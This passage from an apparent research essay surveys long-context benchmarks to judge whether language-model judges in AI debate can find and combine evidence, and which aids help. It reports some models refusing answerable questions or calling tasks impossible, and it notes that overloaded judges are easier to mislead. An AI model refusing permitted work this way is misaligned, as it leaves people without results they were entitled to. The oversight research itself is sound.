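Transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's input back to its output, so every position keeps some of its own content. This favours the last excerpt. If each position keeps half of its own content and takes the other half from attention, the shares after two layers are U-shaped:

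| Share of the last position's content | First excerpt | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

For deeper models, Chowdhury (2026) calculates in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that the middle's influence is of the order of 1/(H − 1)! with H layers, or 1 in 362,880 for ten layers. Chowdhury also found the U shape in untrained GPT-2 and Qwen2 models. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, show that neither causal masking nor residual connections necessarily produce a U shape on their own. Their simulations also suggest that correcting one of these mechanisms doesn't always reduce the dip in the middle.

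Position encoding, which tells a model where each token is, is another common explanation. RoPE, a popular scheme, tends to weaken attention between distant tokens, which favours text near the end. But Chowdhury's untrained models had the same U shape with and without RoPE, so RoPE can't be the only cause. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) treats masking, residual connections and position encoding as competing influences. Its method for predicting how much each token influences the output accounts for residual connections. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its average error was about 85% lower than that of a method based on attention alone.

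Trained models learn to give relevant passages far more attention than others, which can make up for a bad position. But they can also attend in ways that make position matter more. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews research on "attention sinks", which are tokens at the very start of a context that receive a lot of attention even when they are meaningless.

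*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes models' tendency to miss evidence in the middle of a long input to their training data, which gives them too little practice with long texts where the important passage could be anywhere. To test this, the researchers wrote artificial questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some questions depended on a single segment of about 128 tokens, and others on two or more segments. Training Mistral-7B, a small open model, on these questions largely removed its drop in accuracy on evidence in the middle.

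This is compatible with Chowdhury's account, which found that standard training leaves the dip in place but doesn't claim that the dip can't be removed. The architecture probably puts the middle of the input at a disadvantage that suitable training can overcome, which would explain why models with similar architectures differ so much.

Performance doesn't always follow a U-shaped curve, either. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long inputs, placed facts at six depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The models generally did best with text near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with the middle than with the start.

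### Judging claims when the evidence moves

In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested how well five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters judge whether evidence supports a claim, which is harder than finding the answer to a question. The claims came from three fact-checking datasets, HOVER, FEVEROUS and ClimateFEVER. For each claim, the researchers put all the evidence in one block and inserted it at eleven depths in contexts of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The rest of each context was text from Wikipedia's article on llamas.

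The models were usually most accurate when the evidence was at the start or end of the input. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, judged 82% of the FEVEROUS claims correctly when it had only the claim and the evidence, and 62% when it had only the claim. It was right at least 67% of the time when the evidence was at either end of a longer context, but 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the evidence was halfway through 16,000 tokens. The larger and newer Qwen3-32B was right 83% of the time with the evidence in that same position, about as often as when it had only the claim and the evidence.

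Larger models can still be sensitive to where evidence appears. Llama-3.1-70B was less sensitive to position than the 8-billion-parameter version, but its accuracy on ClimateFEVER fell from 83% with the claims alone to 44% when the evidence was 80% of the way through 8,000 tokens. Overlooking the evidence probably can't explain the whole drop, because the model could still have relied on what it already knew. The text about llamas seems to have disrupted its judgment as well.

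Because the evidence always moved as one block, these results don't cover evidence scattered across a context. They apply best to a critic who puts all the important excerpts in a single turn.

Newer models can have the same weakness. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models such as Jev, which pick one of several fixed options without writing out any reasoning, much like a debate judge who gives only a verdict. It compares Jev with two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on questions whose answer depends on one sentence in a text of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three did worst when the sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4%.

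Jev also did worse with longer inputs. On LongBench, a collection of questions about long texts, it was right 93.5% of the time for texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% for texts of around 20,000. Some of this drop may be because the longer texts came with harder questions.

### Length, position and distracting text

Adding text to a context can change its length, the position of the relevant passage, and the amount of text that resembles that passage, all at once. *Context Rot*, a 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber published by the software company Chroma, separates these factors. They tested 18 models by placing a sentence in a collection of essays or research papers and asking a question about it. They kept the question and the sentence the same and changed only the surrounding text.

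In one test, a model had to find a sentence in a text to answer what the best writing advice from a college classmate had been. The sentence said it was to write every week. Placing the sentence at eleven different positions made no notable difference to accuracy. But accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the sentence's wording was less similar to the question's.

They then added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question, such as the classmate's worst advice or a professor's best advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and these effects grew as the text got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Chroma benefits from these findings because it sells search tools that help developers keep inputs short, but it published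 the code so others can repeat the tests.

Position still matters for some models from the same period. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into Balzac's novel series *La Comédie humaine*, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They placed the facts at ten depths in inputs of each of ten lengths, up to the most text each model could accept. Models had to find a stated fact for some questions and draw an inference from the facts for others.

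| Model | Longest input (tokens) | Stated facts, longest input | Inferences, longest input | Effect of depth, averaged over all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 98% | Almost none |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 128,000 | 99% | 92% | Almost none for stated facts |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 89% | 88% | Falls to about 80% at the halfway point |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 175,000 | 68% | 48% | U-shaped, with inferences near 50% in the middle |

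A model's input limit is a poor guide to how well it uses a long input. Results from one test also may not carry over to another. DeepSeek-v3.2 found stated facts at every depth in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, while Duan and colleagues found a dip in performance within 16,000 tokens for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Instructions can also make a model miss evidence. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili told ChatGPT-5-mini to admit not knowing when the answer wasn't in the text, its accuracy on stated facts at the longest input fell from 89% to 72%, because it often refused to answer even when the fact was there. A debate's organisers could easily cause the same problem by telling a judge to reject any claim that the quotes don't establish.

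When ten facts were scattered through the text, Claude-4.5-haiku made at most 20% of the inferences correctly, even when most of the facts were near the start and end, where it normally did well. Each arrangement had only one quiz per instruction, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that scattered evidence is hard for reasons other than position.

### One passage out of eight

OpenAI tests models on long inputs with a benchmark called MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model receives a very long conversation that contains several nearly identical requests, each with its own response. In the eight-needle version, there might be eight requests for a poem about rain, and the model has to keep track of the poems' order so that it can reproduce the sixth.

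Scores rose quickly during 2026. The figures for GPT-5.4 come from a March survey, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. According to the survey, scores from different sources aren't strictly comparable.

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | about 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
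| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

These are averages, so they don't directly measure the effect of position. But GPT-6 Astra made so few errors at the longest inputs that, even if all of them came from the middle fifth of the text, it would still score over 80% there, assuming the test used every position equally often. GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.8% is consistent with either a large drop in the middle or an even loss across all positions.

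Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI might have overcome one of the persistent problems with long inputs. He is probably right about finding a known passage, and OpenAI has since released a more capable model, announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

But a high MRCR score doesn't show that a model can combine evidence from many passages. The answer comes from only one of the eight passages, and the model just has to avoid confusing it with the other seven. If the hospital plan had eight clauses about moving, the equivalent task would be to copy out the sixth. A model could do this perfectly and still fail to notice that the clauses can't all be satisfied. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* nonetheless describes the test as measuring a model's ability to integrate information spread across long documents.

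### When the judge reads only the debate

The strongest models therefore probably have little trouble finding evidence anywhere in a long input when they know what to look for. Small models still have trouble, as do some recent larger ones, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, and specialised ones like Jev. These are plausible judges, because training a model with debate requires many verdicts, which is a reason to choose a cheap judge.

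The judge doesn't have to read the artifact. At 500 words a page, the hospital plan has about 150,000 words, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Khan and colleagues' debates had at most 900 words, or about 1,200 tokens, which is less than the shortest context that Bernardelle and colleagues tested. Length alone does little to reduce a judge's accuracy on inputs that short.

Distracting text is harder to avoid, because most of the text around an excerpt in a debate transcript is probably on the same topic. If the critic quotes a clause about moving surgery, the defender will probably quote another passage about surgery or about moving. The oldest of these experiments is the closest match. GPT-3.5-Turbo was given 20 or 30 short passages chosen for their relevance to one question, and it did badly when the evidence was in the middle, even though the passages came to no more than about 3,000 tokens. Current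 models are far better, but a weak judge can still miss evidence in a short transcript.

Some debates also have to be long. If a critic needs 35 turns to quote enough suspicious passages, and both debaters use 750 characters per turn, the transcript comes to about 13,000 tokens. Duan and colleagues found that all three of their models did worst at lengths in this range when the evidence was in the middle.

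Overlooking one excerpt does little harm when the case rests on ten weak hints, but it can completely hide a contradiction that appears only when excerpts are combined. The order of turns can also matter, because the last speaker's excerpts come at the end, where many of these models use evidence best. Organisers can check for this by giving the judge the same excerpts in different orders. Liu and colleagues propose a similar standard, under which a model uses long inputs reliably only if its accuracy is about the same whether the evidence is in the best or worst position.

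Debate also leaves the debaters to read all 200,000 tokens of the hospital plan and find the excerpts worth quoting. GPT-6 Astra could almost certainly find the clause about the loading bay if someone asked for it. But a critic starts by asking whether the plan is sound, a much vaguer question that shares no wording with the clause. Chroma's tests suggest that long inputs hurt performance more in such cases. If the critic misses the clause on page 148, even a judge that reads the transcript well will never see it.

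## What happens to a language-model judge as the number of excerpts to combine grows?

A model that can find any single passage in a long text may still fail when the verdict depends on many passages. The number of passages that matter can vary separately from the length of the text. The wrong total on page 88 of the hospital plan depends on one passage, whether the plan has 300 pages or 3,000. But a judge checking the claim that most of the plan's estimates are too low needs 400 passages, even if they are copied onto a few sheets of paper. Longer texts usually contain more relevant passages, so a model's score can fall because of the length or because of the number of passages it has to combine. To separate these causes, experiments need to change one and keep the other fixed.

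### Longer texts and more places to check

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) lengthened the text from 10,000 to a million characters but kept the number of relevant facts at two. The model had to combine these two facts, which were placed among unrelated one-sentence facts. For example, one question was which wearable came from a company based in Mumbai. One fact was that Himalaya Inc. had launched a wearable called FitBand, and the other was that Himalaya Inc. was based in Mumbai.

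GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length, including texts about as long as the hospital plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered between 93% and 100% correctly on texts of up to 700,000 characters. This was an easy test because the two facts were easy to tell apart from the others, but it shows that length alone doesn't necessarily stop a model from combining two passages.

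Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave GPT-5.4 a list of random letter strings, which they call words, and asked it to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. The list normally had about 26,000 words and filled 128,000 tokens. When they used shorter words, 60,000 fitted into the same number of tokens, and accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. The model still had to find only five words, but it had more than twice as many places to check.

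A third comparison keeps the length the same but asks questions that depend on more of the text. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,500 questions about real documents in English and Chinese, with equal numbers for each task at each of six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The main models it compared scored 7.3 to 10.8 points lower on tasks that needed evidence from the whole document than on tasks that needed only one part of it. The two groups contained different tasks, so this gap is only a rough measure of how much combining evidence lowers scores. Length had less effect on the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 74.5 on the shortest documents and 71.8 on the longest.

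### Counting what a text contains

A judge deciding whether most of the hospital plan's estimates are too low would need to classify every estimate and then count. Chen and colleagues found that models averaged above 80 on finding passages and on putting events in order, but 57.7 on aggregation, which included working out what share of a set of documents belonged to each category. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which gives most of the credit for a nearly correct order but none for a wrong percentage.

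Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *OOLONG*, studied this kind of task more closely, using short texts that are easy to classify, such as text messages that may or may not be spam. They put as many texts as would fit into one input, each with a date and a user number. The model then had to say, for example, which category was most common, how many messages in a category one user had sent, or whether a category had become more frequent after a certain date. An input of 8,000 tokens holds roughly 130 of these text messages, and one of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,200.

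| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

The models failed mostly at picking out the right messages and counting them, rather than at classifying each one. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to each message for four of the models, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. The gain wasn't consistently larger for longer inputs, as we would expect if classification mistakes were accumulating.

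Many of the failures were missing answers rather than wrong ones. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions because it had used up its reasoning allowance. GPT-5.2 often responded that the task was impossible. It attempted 32% of the questions at that length and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. GPT-5.2 did poorly here even though it is very good at MRCR, the test in which a model reproduces one of several similar passages.

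The scoring is also harsher than a debate would be. When the answer is a number, each unit of error removes a quarter of the remaining credit, so a model that is off by ten gets 6% of the marks. A judge who counted 230 low estimates in the hospital plan when there were 240 would still be right that most of the 400 are too low. If each estimate took as many tokens as a spam message, all 400 would fill about 23,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 82 and 88 at about that length, so it could probably have settled the rate claim if somebody had given it every estimate. Both Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

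Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, gives better evidence that the number of documents matters apart from length. Roig's test, RIKER, uses invented leases, sales reports and staff evaluations generated from a database, so the exact answers are known. Some questions concern one document, such as the monthly rent in a particular lease. Others need many, such as how many leases a landlord has. These are the results for Qwen3-Next-80B, the best of the open models at the two longer lengths:

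| Length of input | Documents | Questions about one document | Questions about many documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 110 | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| 128,000 tokens | 369 | 94.0% | 80.8% |
| 200,000 tokens | 637 | 88.8% | 59.6% |

Both kinds of question used the same inputs, and accuracy on questions about one document hardly dropped as the inputs grew. This suggests that length alone didn't cause the drop on questions about many documents. At 32,000 tokens, where there were only ten leases, nine of the 33 models did better on questions about many documents than on questions about one, but none of the 24 models did at 128,000 tokens. Roig didn't vary the number of relevant documents at a fixed length, so long inputs may by themselves make counting harder.

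### Finding one match and ruling out the rest

PredicateLongBench, the test that Jain and Velingker built from lists of words, shows which parts of the job are difficult. In its simplest version, the model looks for five consecutive words that each contain certain letters, so it can check every word separately. In the alphabetical version it has to compare each word with the next. Other versions ask for all matches instead of one, or for the longest alphabetical run without saying how long that is. The lists filled about 128,000 tokens, and each model did 100 examples of each version. These are the results with the models set to reason at length:

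| What the model had to find | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five words that each contain certain letters | 87% | 95% | 93% |
| All such groups of five | 99% | 93% | 59% |
| All such groups, with many partial matches in the list | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| Five words in alphabetical order | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| The longest run in alphabetical order | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Five words in order, with eight near misses scattered around the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
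| Five words in order, with the near misses next to the answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |

Finding all matches should be harder than finding one, because the model has to check the whole list. Each list had only one match, so the right answer was the same in both versions. Gemini's accuracy fell by 34 points when it was asked for all matches, but GPT-5.4's fell by only two. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher, but the gain isn't real, because all its failures on the easier version were refusals to answer. Among the open models, MiniMax 2.7 lost 20 points, while GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.5 lost no more than three. Having to rule out other matches therefore isn't enough to make a model fail when it can check each word separately.

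Relations between words were harder for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and much harder for the open models, which scored 8% or less. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97% on them when it was given the length of the run, but only 23% when it had to find the longest run, which required comparing neighbouring words throughout the list while keeping track of the longest run so far.

The near misses were even more damaging. Each was five words in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair in the middle. Eight of them among some 26,000 words brought every model down to 2% or less. But when Jain and Velingker moved the same near misses next to the right answer, all three models in the table did at least as well as with no near misses, and Gemini rose from 43% to 64%. GLM 5.1 didn't recover, scoring 2% compared with 8% without near misses. The researchers suggest that the models can find the cluster because it is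 distinctive, and then examine it carefully.

Scattered near misses did less harm in lists made from the words of real documents, where the runs were six to ten words long. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%, and Gemini rose from 6% to 11%. So the collapse to almost zero may depend on the random strings in the artificial lists.

The models failed most often because they ran out of tokens. They could write at most 16,000, including their reasoning, and some used them up by copying out long stretches of the list. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 found 92% of the alphabetical runs instead of 62%. Its accuracy on the harder versions also rose but stayed lower. Raising the limit to 64,000 tokens didn't help Claude Opus 4.6 on five lists where it had run out. It either ran out again or wrote more than 50,000 tokens and then refused to answer.

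Judging a rate claim is most like the versions of the task that ask for all matches or for the longest run, because the judge has to check every estimate and keep a running count. The results suggest that a good model can apply a simple test to thousands of items, but becomes unreliable when it must also keep a record or when many items almost pass the test. Estimates that are slightly too low would be near misses of this kind.

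The results give mixed evidence on how well a judge can detect joint contradictions. Checking alphabetical order requires comparing only two words at a time, while the hospital's moving clauses conflict only when the judge considers all three. Jain and Velingker leave relations among three or more items to future research. But the strongest models did far better when the candidates were next to one another, and the critic in a debate quotes the clauses side by side. Noticing the exception for agency technicians in a list of six clauses is much like spotting a swapped pair, and it should be far easier than noticing it in a 300-page plan.

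### Evidence that takes several steps

The hospital's scanner argument is a chain, so a reader who finds one passage knows what to look for next. OpenAI's GraphWalks tests something similar. The model receives a long list of links between points in a network and has to trace routes through it, for example by finding every point within a certain number of steps of a starting point. As Jain and Velingker point out, reading the list once in order isn't enough. A link near the beginning may become relevant only after the model has found another near the end.

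Banerjee and colleagues compared questions that need one step with questions that need two, in texts of up to a million characters taken from books. In one text, a man called Stuart mentions that he has been vegan for years. The one-step question asks who can't eat fish-based meals. The two-step question asks who can't eat brandade, so the model also has to know that brandade is made from salt cod.

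The extra step made the evidence much harder to find for a search system that ranks passages by similarity to the question. The sentence about Stuart doesn't resemble a question about brandade, and a critic looking for the loading-bay clause has the same problem. In a text of 10,000 characters, the system had to return 1,900 characters to guarantee that it included everything needed to answer a two-step question. In a text of a million characters, it had to return more than 202,000, about a fifth. One-step questions required far less text.

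They also inserted a sentence explaining what brandade is and asked the models to cite every line they had relied on. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited both sentences at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the one about Stuart 65% of the time and the one about brandade 21% of the time. It may have been able to identify brandade without that sentence, so the low citation rate doesn't necessarily show a failure to combine evidence.

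Another version included false statements, such as that falafel contains minced lamb, to test whether models rely on the text or on what they already know. GLM-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 72%, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 28% to 8%. This matters because a judge may have to accept unusual facts in a plan, such as that radiology and surgery share technicians in this hospital, even if most hospitals are organised differently.

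Models can also reach the right answer without all the evidence. Banerjee and colleagues asked models 50 questions about news articles, and each question required two to four facts from different articles. The input included all the necessary articles and 20 others. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered 86%, 82% and 78% of the questions correctly, but they answered correctly and cited every necessary fact for only 28%, 8% and 28% of the questions. A model may have used a fact without citing it, or it may have guessed correctly from part of the evidence, which is risky if a debater has chosen that part.

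Tests of conversation memory come closest to measuring accuracy by the number of passages needed. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used questions about ten very long, multi-session conversations. Earlier annotators had marked which turns support each answer. Claude Opus 4.5 received only what a memory system had retrieved.

| Memory system | One supporting turn | Three or more supporting turns |
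|---|---|---|
| QEMem, the system that Li and colleagues propose | 94.0% | 82.1% |
| MemR³ | 90.1% | 59.8% |
| NEMORI | 84.8% | 64.1% |
| SimpleMem | 83.8% | 73.9% |

The drop with QEMem is about what one would expect if the system had an independent 94% chance of handling each turn correctly, since 0.94³ is 83%. At that rate, it would correctly answer only 54% of questions that needed ten turns. This extrapolation is crude because questions with more supporting turns also differ in other ways, and many of them ask for lists or counts.

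Most of the loss seems to happen during retrieval, before the model starts to reason. NEMORI retrieved all the supporting turns for only 69% of the questions, and the model answered about 93% of those correctly. In a debate, the critic does the searching, so the table is better evidence of whether a critic would find all the clauses than of whether a judge could combine them. The 93% isn't a good estimate for the judge either, because fewer than one in ten of the questions it covers were in the category that requires several pieces of evidence.

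A judge that has every relevant passage can still fail to connect two passages about the same thing, lose count, run out of space for reasoning, or replace a surprising statement with a more expected one. In the experiment with labelled messages, GPT-5 and the other models had complete information but still failed on many of the longer inputs.

### Weighing weak clues

All these questions have definite answers, but the judge has to decide how strongly the critic's ten hints support the conclusion that the planners worked backwards from the budget. *NOT UNTIL THE EVIDENCE SAYS SO* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tests this kind of judgment with investigations of accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. A model requests pieces of evidence from a case file, which typically holds about a hundred, then either closes the case and states the cause or leaves it open and explains what is missing.

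In one case, a small plane failed to climb on two takeoffs, and on the third it rose about 20 feet and hit trees. A later test found that one engine cylinder was weak, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. Official investigators concluded that the engine had partly lost power for unknown reasons. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, treated the weak cylinder as proof of a serious engine defect and closed the case. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the cause of the power loss couldn't be determined, but closed the case anyway.

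Gemini identified the right cause in 84% of the cases, but 91% of its answers presented as established something the evidence only suggested. It closed all 23 cases it should have closed, but also 17 of the 41 that the official reports had left undetermined. A judge like this might well notice that the ten hints point to the budget, but then treat a 60% probability as proof.

Bi and colleagues also removed the evidence needed for a correct conclusion. Gemini closed the case only seven percentage points less often than when they removed the same number of other items. Ideally, it would have left nearly all the cases missing the needed evidence open. Some of the removed facts may still have appeared elsewhere in the file, since the researchers could rule this out for only 20 of their 62 cases. Even so, whether Gemini reached a conclusion seems to have depended rather little on whether it had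 the evidence for one.

Training Qwen3.5-9B on investigations written by a stronger model reduced the share of its answers that overstated the evidence from 97% to 35%. But the model also became too cautious, closing only 45% of the cases it should have closed. Further training that rewarded only the right decision raised that share to 81%, while the model still left 85% of the undetermined cases open. The extra training also made its decisions depend somewhat less on the evidence.

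These investigators gathered their own evidence, and nobody argued against them. In a debate, the defender of the hospital plan would point out that the clues don't amount to proof, which could restrain an overconfident judge. The results also don't show whether a model overweights each clue or combines the clues wrongly. The strong models that Shao and colleagues tested combined reports well, but their prompt stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were. In the hospital debate, the judge would have to estimate both from the wording of the excerpts.

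Noticing redundancy is probably a separate difficulty, since their smaller model overcounted copied reports even when the prompt identified them as copies. A judge of the hospital plan would have to work out, without being told, that several hints might share one cause.

Model judges may also favour a case because it contains more material. The judges that Khan and colleagues used favoured longer arguments, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques for a similar reason. Roig lists a preference for long answers and a tendency to defer to apparent authority among the known biases of model judges, and a critic with many citations might benefit from both.

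The effect of the citations themselves is hard to isolate, because an argument with ten quotations is usually longer than one with three and may contain more real evidence. Researchers could isolate it by keeping an argument's length the same and replacing some of its reasoning with quotations that repeat evidence already given. If the judge became more confident, it would be responding to the number of quotations rather than the evidence in them.

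### From questions to verdicts

Most of the drops in accuracy above come from inputs of 100,000 tokens or more, with hundreds or thousands of items to check. A debate transcript is usually far shorter, and the critic explains which excerpts belong together and why. A strong model that fails to find six clauses in a long plan may relate them easily once the critic has quoted them. The results therefore underestimate a judge who reads only the debate, except where a rate claim requires hundreds of excerpts.

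They may also be too optimistic because the irrelevant parts of an ordinary document aren't designed to mislead, whereas a defender can search 300 pages for the clauses that look most like exceptions. The random lists show how much near misses can hurt performance, although the models also had to search those lists.

Failures can also be harder to detect when a judge chooses between two debaters than when it answers a counting question. A model that runs out of space or calls the task impossible gets no marks on a counting question, but if it has to choose between the critic and the defender, it will be right about half the time by guessing. An accuracy of 75% could then mean that the judge combined the excerpts in only half of the debates and guessed in the rest.

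How much a judge is allowed to reason before answering could matter as much as the number of excerpts. In the word lists, when GPT-5.4 could check each word separately, it scored 96% without reasoning and 95% with it. But it found only 2% of the alphabetical runs without reasoning, compared with 62% with it. Even with the near misses next to the answer, GPT-5.4 found only 5% of the runs without reasoning and 70% with it, while Claude Opus 4.6 found 30% without reasoning and 98% with it. A judge that answers without reasoning might therefore check every quotation correctly and still miss what the quotations imply together.

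## Which aids let a judge combine more excerpts?

The people who run a debate can help a judge by allowing room to reason, asking for fewer verdicts at a time, changing the layout of the evidence, having the judge write notes or scores, or putting summaries between the judge and the text. A judge has to notice the words that matter, remember them, relate them to one another and weigh them, and most aids help with only one or two of these tasks.

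### Fewer verdicts at a time

Decision load is the number of separate verdicts a judge has to give in one sitting or one model call. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) varied this number while keeping the evidence the same. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 judged an attempt to reproduce a research paper in code, using 116 criteria on which experts had already graded the attempt. The model gave either all 116 verdicts in one call or one verdict in each of 116 calls, and every call included the attempt.

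They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the judge and the experts each pass half the criteria, they will agree on about half by chance, so agreeing on 90% gives a kappa of 0.8.

The separate calls reached a kappa of 0.79, and the single call reached 0.60. A single call with more room to write and an instruction to take the criteria one by one also reached 0.60. Akinwande and colleagues count this as the same total budget, but that call could write at most 8,000 tokens, while each of the 116 separate calls could write up to 1,500. Lack of space might explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because more space alone changed kappa by no more than 0.04 in their test with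 the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Judging several criteria per call can work better than judging one. With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, groups of 32 criteria reached 0.86, compared with 0.73 for single criteria and 0.70 for all of them at once. The groups also used about a twenty-third of the input tokens that single criteria needed, because every call has to include the submission again. The judge can also fill in a table in a single call, with a supporting quote and a verdict for each criterion. For Opus 4.8, this was about as good as dividing the work when there were 16 criteria, but kappa was 0.17 lower when there were 116.

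How much it helps to divide the work depends on the judge and the task. On legal documents that lawyers had graded, Opus 4.8's kappa fell from 0.67 with four criteria per call to 0.54 with twenty. But dividing the work didn't help when the judge could check each item by reading it directly, as with 64 separate code changes.

All these experiments divide many verdicts among calls, but most global flaws need one verdict based on many excerpts. For example, the critic's claim about the moving weekends is a single verdict, and splitting its three clauses among calls would hide the conflict.

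Akinwande and colleagues also tried breaking each verdict into parts. A model split each criterion into two to four checks, judged each one against the evidence, and combined the answers in a final call that didn't include the evidence. Agreement with the experts fell in seven of eleven combinations of dataset and judge, and rose in three. The largest gain, 0.118, came on a submission whose criteria split neatly into parts that the judge could verify.

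Their closest test to a global flaw used 22 standard questions about the risk of bias in clinical trials. The human experts cited a single paragraph for only 13% of their answers and otherwise drew on the whole study. Answering one question per call raised the kappa of Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest judge, from 0.34 to 0.42. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 gained nothing, and no judge got above 0.47. Fewer verdicts can give a weak judge more attention for each one, but combining evidence from a whole study remained hard. (Experts may also disagree with one another on such questions.)

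Rate claims are an exception, because each of the hospital plan's 400 estimates needs its own verdict on whether it is too low. A judge could assess about 31 estimates in each of thirteen calls, and an ordinary program could add up the results. The judge then wouldn't have to count, a task models did badly on when given long lists of messages. This wouldn't correct for a judge that is too strict, since it would be too strict in all thirteen calls.

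Dividing the verdicts has a further advantage, which is that an overloaded judge is easier to mislead.

### Less text, and a citation for every complaint

A judge may more easily notice what matters when it has less to read. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a paper by employees of the company Hosho, tested this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in 166 answers that AI systems had written from retrieved passages. When given the full passages, Gemini found 92.7% of the errors that human annotators had marked and raised 3.36 false alarms per error-free answer.

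When the judge saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the errors, or 98% as many as it found with the full text. But false alarms rose to 3.73, and the result missed the target set beforehand. Cutting text may have helped so little because irrelevant text did little harm. Mixing the right passages with as many as ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only two to five points.

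Requiring a citation worked better. When the source sentences were numbered and the judge had to cite one for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88, and the share of errors found fell by only half a point. Telling the judge which kinds of fault to report removed even more false alarms, an average of 3.59 per error-free answer across the arrangements tested, but didn't help it find more errors. These are single runs with one judge model, so the small differences could easily change in a repeat.

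In a debate, the critic already selects the relevant text. The experiment suggests that a judge loses little from this if the error concerns one claim and the decisive sentences resemble it. The evidence for a global flaw often doesn't resemble the claim it supports. For example, the sentence that lets an agency supply extra technicians might not mention moving weekends, and no sentence in the hospital plan resembles the claim that the planners started with the budget. Citations help the judge notice hints by sending them back to the exact words, but a judge could correctly cite all ten hints and still count the same evidence six times.

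### Notes, lists of cases and maps

Many courts let jurors take notes, and a judge in a debate could do the same. Notes mainly help the judge hold excerpts in mind. A line such as "page 262: radiology and surgery, technicians" keeps together details that people tend to remember separately and then mix up. Notes probably matter less in a debate, where the judge can reread the excerpts, than in a courtroom, where jurors hear testimony only once.

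But a note-taker has to decide what matters before hearing the rest of the case. Someone who wrote that line before seeing the other two clauses might well leave out "unless an agency supplies extra technicians" because the exception looked unimportant. Two hours later, the judge may trust the note and never return to page 262.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested something similar with a model that judged summaries of long documents. When the model restated the source before judging, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5% and it raised more false alarms, even though the restatements were largely faithful. Restating the grading instructions instead did more harm, so some of the loss may come from the extra writing rather than from omissions in the restatements. People's notes may work differently, but it still seems safer for a judge to use notes to find the relevant excerpts and then reread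 those excerpts before deciding.

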